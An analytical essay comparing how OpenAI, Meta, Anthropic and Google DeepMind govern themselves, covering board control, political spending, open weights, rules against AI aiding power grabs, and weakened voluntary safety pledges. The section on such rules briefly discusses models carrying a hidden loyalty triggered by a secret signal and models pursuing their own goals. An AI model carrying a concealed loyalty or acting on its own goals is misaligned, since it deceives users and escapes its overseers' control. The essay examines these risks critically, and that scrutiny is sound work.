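It is fairest to judge each company by the standard it set for itself, which is higher for OpenAI and Meta than for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Here, a company's conduct is "consistent" if it fits that standard, "inconsistent" if it conflicts with it, and "unknown" if the evidence doesn't show which.

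### Who can remove the chief executive

| | Who chooses the board? | Who could remove the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace the board |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, which the foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three | The board, whose majority the trust can replace |
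| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, owns it outright | Alphabet's management |

Zuckerberg controls Meta through a class of shares that carry ten votes each. In 2025 he owned about 13% of the company and held about 61% of the votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors. In August he promised the independent directors a say over new models, but he could also replace them if they refused him something.

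OpenAI's foundation controls the company because it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. It owned about 26% of the company after the October 2025 reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft. A committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. Altman received no shares in the reorganisation, so he can't outvote other shareholders as Zuckerberg can. But the foundation's directors choose their own successors, Altman is one of these directors, and nearly all of them also joined the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

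On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff.

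In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter count only three companies that have given anybody the job of protecting a mission against investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board spent years fighting its parent company. Fried argues that OpenAI's reorganisation did not solve the underlying problem.

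Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect a growing number of directors. They now have the right to elect four of the seven. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve.

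The trust's majority was weaker in practice. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would in a vote on his own job. The agreement that governs the trust was also not public at that point, so outsiders couldn't tell how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

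Anthropic then changed who controls the other board seats. Its founders previously had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. When Anthropic went public in November, it issued a single "Class F" share to a company owned by seven of its co-founders. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares Anthropic sells. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that this vote elects three directors, so the founders can fill all three seats. Before the IPO, outside investors had chosen one of those directors.

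Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast the share's vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share votes the same way as ordinary shareholders. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Buyers of ordinary shares were told plainly that they would generally be unable to change the outcome of a vote, and Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, have no general vote.

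A good argument for this arrangement is that ordinary investors with the power to elect the board might well replace anyone who tried to keep Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be made safe. The company told investors that the seven founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Musk made a similar argument to OpenAI's other founders in 2017, when he said his control would be temporary, and Sutskever and Brockman refused to rely on it. Giving power to seven people is safer than giving it to one, and the trust still elects a majority of the board. But Anthropic's founders didn't need new votes to keep investors from controlling the board, because the trust could already do that. Anthropic could have given the votes to the trust or to a body outside the company.

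The founders also have some influence over the trust. Trustees choose their successors but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent but exempts companies that someone controls, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's rules formally allow roughly what OpenAI's staff achieved by threatening to resign.

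*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could still remove Dario Amodei by electing directors willing to do it. Nobody knows whether they would, or whether the staff would let the decision stand.

Google DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet can overrule Hassabis, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes.

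Meta is inconsistent on control, because Zuckerberg says nobody should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence but keeps enough votes to make Meta's decisions alone. It is unknown whether OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent. OpenAI's foundation has real legal powers, but its predecessor's only attempt to use them against Altman failed. Anthropic's trust is a serious check on paper, but the Class F share moved power towards the people Amodei said needed checking. Google DeepMind's structure is consistent with Hassabis's proposal, because he asked for an outside referee for AI models, not a particular kind of ownership.

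### Wealth pledges and Gulf money

Anthropic's founders have been much more willing to give away money than voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offering price of $83, each holding is worth nearly $20 billion, so the seven pledges total more than $110 billion. Very few people have pledged so much, and it would be an odd pledge for someone who only wanted to get rich from AI.

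But a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have an equal say over the Class F vote. Mark Zuckerberg once wanted a similar arrangement at Facebook. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to causes they chose, through a company they controlled. The next year Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth without losing his majority of the votes. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017. Anthropic set up its arrangement before the public could buy shares, so public investors can't say the rules changed after they bought.

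Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares in a fund for charitable purposes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The fund's stake in the company can rise as the company grows. Its 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The shares carry no general votes, and Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public may receive some of the money but has no right to decide how it is spent.

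Anthropic has taken money from governments that Amodei regards as dangerous. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi Arabian investors on national security grounds. In July 2025 Amodei told employees in a memo, which soon leaked, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy. He argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, since its rivals were taking it.

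Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Weeks before that round, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ranked undemocratic countries with large data centres third on his list of those who might use AI to seize power.

He tried to limit the danger by distinguishing, in the memo, between taking Gulf money and building large data centres in the Gulf, which he thought would give authoritarian governments far more leverage. He also recognised that investors can gain "soft power" when a company hopes they will invest again. The Class F share now protects Anthropic from some of this influence, since the Gulf funds can't outvote the founders. OpenAI, which took money from MGX earlier, has gone further by agreeing to a very large data centre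 project in Abu Dhabi.

The wealth pledges are consistent with Amodei's warnings about the concentration of wealth, as long as the founders keep them, but the Gulf investment conflicts with his warnings about authoritarian power. He had a commercial reason and was candid with his staff, but every company in the race gives the same reason for doing what it would rather not do. OpenAI's Gulf project spreads data centres to another country, which fits Altman's wish to build them all over the world. It is harder to see how the project gives power to the people who live there, because they can't vote out their government.

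### Political spending and state laws

Altman has said that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, which in practice mostly means legislatures. AI companies and their leaders began spending heavily on elections in 2025 and have since had considerable influence over who is elected to those legislatures.

The largest of the new groups is Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year, and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Meta started its own super PACs to back state candidates friendly to the industry, and by February 2026 it was preparing to spend about $65 million. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which works with super PACs that support candidates who favour AI safeguards.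 These figures predate the main campaign, so the totals by November were probably higher.

Anthropic spent much less than Meta, and less than the Brockmans, but it used the same method. A voter who dislikes companies paying to choose lawmakers has reason to object to all three. They were paying for different things, however. Anthropic supported candidates who wanted to restrict companies like itself, although some of those restrictions would also burden its competitors.

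Brockman's donations were personal, so OpenAI can say that it didn't make them. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, described this as giving with some "plausible deniability", and half seriously recommended it to Anthropic. OpenAI itself is now fairly friendly to state laws. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which require the largest developers to publish information about their safety testing and report serious incidents.

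OpenAI supports New York's RAISE Act, but its president helped fund Leading the Future, which targeted the act's sponsor, state legislator Alex Bores. In November 2025, Bores became the first politician the group singled out for defeat. OpenAI's executives may disagree with one another, or the company may have disliked the bill until it passed in a weaker form. New York's governor narrowed the act before signing it in December.

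OpenAI's earlier record points towards the second explanation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws. That autumn, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had criticised the company, demanding messages about SB 53. One of them, Encode, had campaigned for the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was secretly funding the nonprofits. Even if that was the reason, a campaign group with a handful of staff could reasonably conclude that lobbying against OpenAI was risky.

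Meta opposed SB 1047 too, though it called the final version of SB 53 a positive step. In mid-2025, lobbyists for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft urged senators to support a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Amodei had opposed it in a newspaper article as "far too blunt an instrument".

Wanting Congress to override state laws isn't undemocratic in itself, because voters elect Congress too, but it matters what would replace those laws. The 2025 ban would have replaced them with nothing. OpenAI now says it supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once there is a comprehensive federal law that requires government testing of the most capable models. That is defensible, and close to what Amodei and Hassabis want. But if Congress passed the override first and the testing never followed, this would amount to the old position of replacing state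 laws with nothing.

Anthropic's record is better but imperfect. Leicht notes that it was the only large developer that didn't reject SB 1047 outright. But it asked legislators to drop the parts that would have created a new agency and let the state act before a disaster. After they made many changes, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, but Bores disputed this. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, when most of the industry still preferred no such law.

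That support harmed Anthropic's interests. Leicht wrote in late 2025 that the company's distance from the Trump administration was already causing friction with officials whose help it needs on exports and other matters, and was apparently why it had not been invited to a White House event on AI. Sacks was publicly attacking the company. A few months later, it lost government business over the Pentagon dispute. Leicht also suggested a more calculating motive, that a company expecting a backlash against the technology industry may benefit from having kept its distance. But Anthropic could not count on this, and it was losing favour in the meantime.

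Meta is inconsistent, because it says that no small group should decide what is best for humanity but has spent tens of millions of dollars on electing lawmakers who will leave such decisions to the industry. OpenAI is also inconsistent, though less so since it began supporting state laws. If Altman wants people to believe in the company's democratic principle, he could publicly oppose the campaign against Bores or ask Brockman to stop funding it. Anthropic is mostly consistent, since it has asked for rules and usually supported the ones proposed. Google's consistency is unknown. Hassabis called for a federal watchdog a year after lobbyists for Google had tried to stop the states from regulating, and Congress has not yet given the company a chance to support or oppose such a body.

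### Which models the companies have published

OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, after withholding the largest version for some months, and then released no language model's weights for nearly six years. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 embarrassed the American laboratories, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss that August in two sizes. The smaller could run on a good laptop and the larger on a single data centre chip, and the licence let people use them for almost anything, including competing products. The models were valuable to a start-up or a hospital that wanted a model of its own, but OpenAI kept its best model closed.

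Meta, by contrast, began publishing a series of capable models called Llama in 2023. In July 2024 it released the largest of them, Llama 3.1, with an essay in which Zuckerberg said open models would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". But Meta kept some control by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission to use the models, which in effect excluded its biggest rivals.

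A year later, after a disappointing Llama 4, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a closed model. In August Zuckerberg criticised laboratories for keeping powerful models for themselves, which Meta had started doing four months earlier.

In the same essay he promised to resume publishing "some" models. Releasing a modest model would keep that promise but wouldn't meet the standard he applied to others. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model in early December came from Amazon, even after Meta released Muse Glimmer. Meta has the budget to do better if spreading power is its priority.

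Anthropic had published no model weights by August 2026. Amodei never promised to publish any, but his objection is to publishing dangerous models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, and several of its old models are weaker than ones anybody can already download, so it could publish one at little risk to the public. It may worry about revealing its methods, or see no benefit to itself. But it has given away some useful software. In December 2025 it handed the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to other programs, to a foundation it doesn't control.

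Google DeepMind keeps its Gemini models closed but has published smaller ones, called Gemma, since February 2024. Hassabis asked for checks on frontier models but did not promise to publish the models, so his company has done somewhat more than he committed it to.

Meta has published far more models than Anthropic, but its conduct is inconsistent with its words. It said open models were needed to keep power from concentrating, then closed its best ones. Anthropic has published the least but is consistent, because it never promised to publish its models. OpenAI's 2026 principles emphasise access rather than ownership, and gpt-oss is consistent with them, but one release in six years does little for the larger hope that people everywhere will "hold power". The models a company has published are a better measure of how much it has spread AI than whether it kept its word.

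### Rules against helping the company seize power

Each company could also limit its own use of its AI, which would give some protection against the kind of coup Davidson and his co-authors described.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues address this danger by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seeking illegitimate power have always needed. They want it to refuse to help such people, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it fairly, such as by winning an election or building a better product, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also lists a handful of things Claude must never do, whatever reasons it is given, and one is helping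 anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or the armed forces.

Anthropic has told Claude to disobey the company in some cases, which few companies have done with their own products. If the rule works, an Anthropic executive couldn't use Claude to rig an election or spy on opponents. The rule also fits Amodei's January proposal for public commitments of this kind.

The rule has some large gaps, though:

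- The absolute ban covers only extreme cases. Claude has to use its judgement about lesser ones, and it might not recognise a gradual accumulation of power made up of ordinary business tasks.
- The constitution applies to the general models that Anthropic sells to the public. Askell and colleagues say that some models for specialised purposes don't fully fit it.
- Anthropic trains Claude, and the constitution asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining by Anthropic's official processes. So people in charge of those processes could train the rule away, or train a new model that never had it.

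Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or using Claude harmfully, and that it hopes to strengthen them in ways that make it easier for outsiders to trust the company. Because the mechanisms are internal, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that they exist.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI says that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic processes. These commitments partly overlap with Anthropic's, but they are mainly promises about what OpenAI will permit, and the Spec gives OpenAI's own rules the highest authority over its models. It has no instruction as direct as Anthropic's to refuse the company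 itself. An OpenAI model might refuse to help OpenAI's leaders carry out a coup because a coup would break other rules in the Spec, but OpenAI hasn't said so clearly.

Meta has published no comparable rule for its models. The personal agents Zuckerberg described would help if Meta built them that way, since an agent that serves its user shouldn't secretly serve Meta's owner. Google DeepMind publishes a framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't cover what Google may do with them. In February 2025 Google dropped an earlier pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

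Outsiders can check some of this by asking a public model to help with a power grab and seeing whether it refuses. Researchers can repeat the test thousands of times, disguising the request in different ways. These tests provide useful evidence about the model on sale, but little about a model the company uses only internally, or about a hidden loyalty that appears only when the right person gives the right signal. Anthropic's secret weakening of Fable 5 was much milder, but it showed that a company can hide such differences in treatment from its users.

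Open weights would make checking easier, because researchers could examine a model without the company's cooperation and be sure the company hadn't changed it since. But they would also make the rule useless against everyone else, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. A rule of this kind works only while someone controls the model, and outsiders most need to check whoever has that control.

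Anthropic's written rule is consistent with Amodei's warnings and goes further than anything its rivals have published. It is not known whether Anthropic obeys the rule or whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Meta and Google DeepMind have published too little for anyone to test. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could find out whether the two companies keep their word if they are allowed to inspect internal models and training records and to publish their findings even when the companies object.

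## What the charge means for trust in self-governance

Until outside evaluators can do this, AI companies largely govern themselves. They write their own safety rules, judge whether they have followed them and decide when to change them. Everyone else has to trust them to keep their word, which matters most when doing so is expensive. A promise to test a model for a week costs little to keep, but one to hold back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one could cost billions of dollars.

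A gap between a company's words and its conduct is evidence of how it behaves when following its principles would put it at a disadvantage. The reason for the gap matters less for trust in self-governance than for the charge of hypocrisy, because the public faces the same risk whether the company never meant its promise or broke it under competitive pressure.

The companies' promises about spreading power are mostly too vague to assess. Their safety promises are more precise, and researchers have checked how well the companies have kept them. Competition makes both kinds of promise harder to keep.

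### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

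The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon made up the rest of the top six, each with at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A company could score zero just because the researchers found no public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments didn't oblige companies to publish any, and the White House had set up no way of checking whether companies kept them. Security teams also have good reasons not to describe their defences. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, and some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The 53% therefore means that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public couldn't tell whether they had kept nearly half of their promises,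 rather than that they had broken them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Musk's xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

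The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

The grades deserve some caution. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the campaign group that OpenAI subpoenaed that year. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The finding about pauses depends much less on their opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

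### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Its "if-then" commitments required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause if it couldn't provide them in time.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

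Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests had become ambiguous. Its models knew enough biology to pass the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Slower studies finished only after it had built more powerful models.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety rules.
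- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

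The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

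Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The footnote is a poor defence against them, because Anthropic benefited from looking bound for over two years.

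The timing of the changes also makes self-governance harder to trust. Anthropic's old policy required it to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, once the model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard, it had narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

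Neither change proves bad faith. People often discover what a rule requires only shortly before they have to follow it, and Anthropic published a risk report on its newest model even though it didn't think the threshold required one. But a safety rule can't restrain a company much if the company loosens it just before it takes effect.

Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports explain why it went ahead with its models and cover some that it uses only internally. Since an April update, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of the reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and has met some of its new goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it was nearly three months ahead of schedule in finishing an automated system for finding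 ways around its biological weapons filters.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it won't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They also think that if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

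If Anthropic's reasons are good, they apply to every voluntary promise that would put a company behind its rivals. Anthropic has in effect explained why the public shouldn't rely on such promises, including its own.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it then said it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to make them safer, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

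The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards, and the new version still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The clause about rivals matters more, because it lets one careless company lower the standard for another. However, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) would require OpenAI to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

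OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders have the final say. In the same revision, OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work, but dropped from the framework the risk that its models could be used to manipulate people, leaving that to its other rules. An outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the new version as clearer but not much of a commitment, because it gave too little detail about how sure OpenAI had to be.

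The framework had its most demanding test in August 2026, when OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The company paused some training and expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covered, a substantial sacrifice for a company that is always short of chips. This is among the best evidence that a frontier company will give up resources to meet its own safety standards, though the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI other reasons to act.

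OpenAI also began rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September it released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The 2025 framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI also decided whether they were.

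The new rules may turn out stricter. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts about how OpenAI polices itself. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

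### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had to win back public trust in the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones.

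In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing its waste, for example, but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone.

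In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. American factories had been legally required to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so they could follow 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from a factory of its size in the same branch of the industry.

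Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other companies. In some of King and Lenox's models they improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. So the study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace.

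Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members of the programme. Economists call this adverse selection. A company with a poor record gains the most from looking like its cleaner competitors, and membership takes little effort if nobody checks its conduct or expels it. Each poor performer that joins makes membership a less reliable sign of good behaviour. A related problem, moral hazard, begins after a company joins. The programme's good name protects the company from criticism, so it has less reason to make an effort.

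King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately. They also warned against generalising from one programme.

Adverse selection is harder to find in AI. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so they had no non-signatories to compare them with. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the companies with the most detailed safety policies generally got the best grades. But the reviewers gave slightly higher grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and two other companies for signing safety commitments, although none of the four had published a safety framework. Signing improved their grades without any evidence that they had changed their behaviour, which is how a voluntary programme can come to protect poor performers.

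American nuclear power companies did better with their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It succeeded partly because it had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice passed its findings about a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and punish them.

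The chemical industry eventually moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. King and Lenox could do that research only because the law required factories to disclose their emissions. Wang and colleagues had no comparable data, so they relied on what AI companies chose to publish.

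### What the public thinks of the companies

Few polls measure trust in AI companies as opposed to fear of AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". The results, published in April 2025, showed that 59% had little or no confidence. So did 55% of the roughly 1,000 AI experts Pew asked the same question, many of whom presumably knew the companies well.

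Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans in 2025 how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 31% answered "some" or "a lot", up from 21% two years earlier. The question covered all businesses that use AI, so it measures trust in banks and shops as well as in OpenAI.

In an older poll that asked about self-regulation more directly, 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. YouGov conducted it in 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. All three polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' retreat from their promises to pause, so they can't show how the public reacted to either.

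Distrust of the companies doesn't necessarily mean trust in government regulation. In the same Pew survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei, who said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the big decisions, now wants the law to make some of them. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers with five main parts:

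- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block training that it considered too risky.
- A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The plan addresses the main weakness of voluntary promises. A company that pauses under a law binding all its American rivals doesn't lose its place to them, though it could still lose ground to China.

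Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in 1971, arguing that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A large company can do this mainly by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or by gaining so much influence over the regulator that the rules stop restraining it.

The first way works because many compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company could sincerely support the law and still gain from it.

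The second way is a risk with any law about frontier AI because, as Scott pointed out, officials depend on the companies' expertise. Anthropic had drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger than the similar Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz generally wants stricter regulation than Sacks does, so people on both sides of the argument have reason to worry about a company that writes its own rules.

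Sacks's charge is incomplete, though, because a company can also benefit from no regulation. Without a law, the leading developers keep all the discretion they have used to loosen their safety policies. Whether a law would entrench them depends on its terms.

### The laws already in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

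The computing threshold alone exempts most start-ups. A good chip from 2023 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model, so reaching 10²⁶ would take nearly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million for a single training run. The cost will fall as chips improve, and the law will then cover smaller companies unless California raises the threshold. The revenue test would still give them some protection.

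SB 53 doesn't fit the usual picture of regulatory capture, because its main weakness is that it requires too little of large developers. It doesn't require outside testing, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. A developer must follow its own published framework, but it can weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains any important changes.

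Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises from becoming legally binding. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with the laws in California and the European Union, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework. This arrangement is understandable, since companies might promise less if every promise became a legal duty. But it makes the promises most relevant to future dangers the hardest to enforce.

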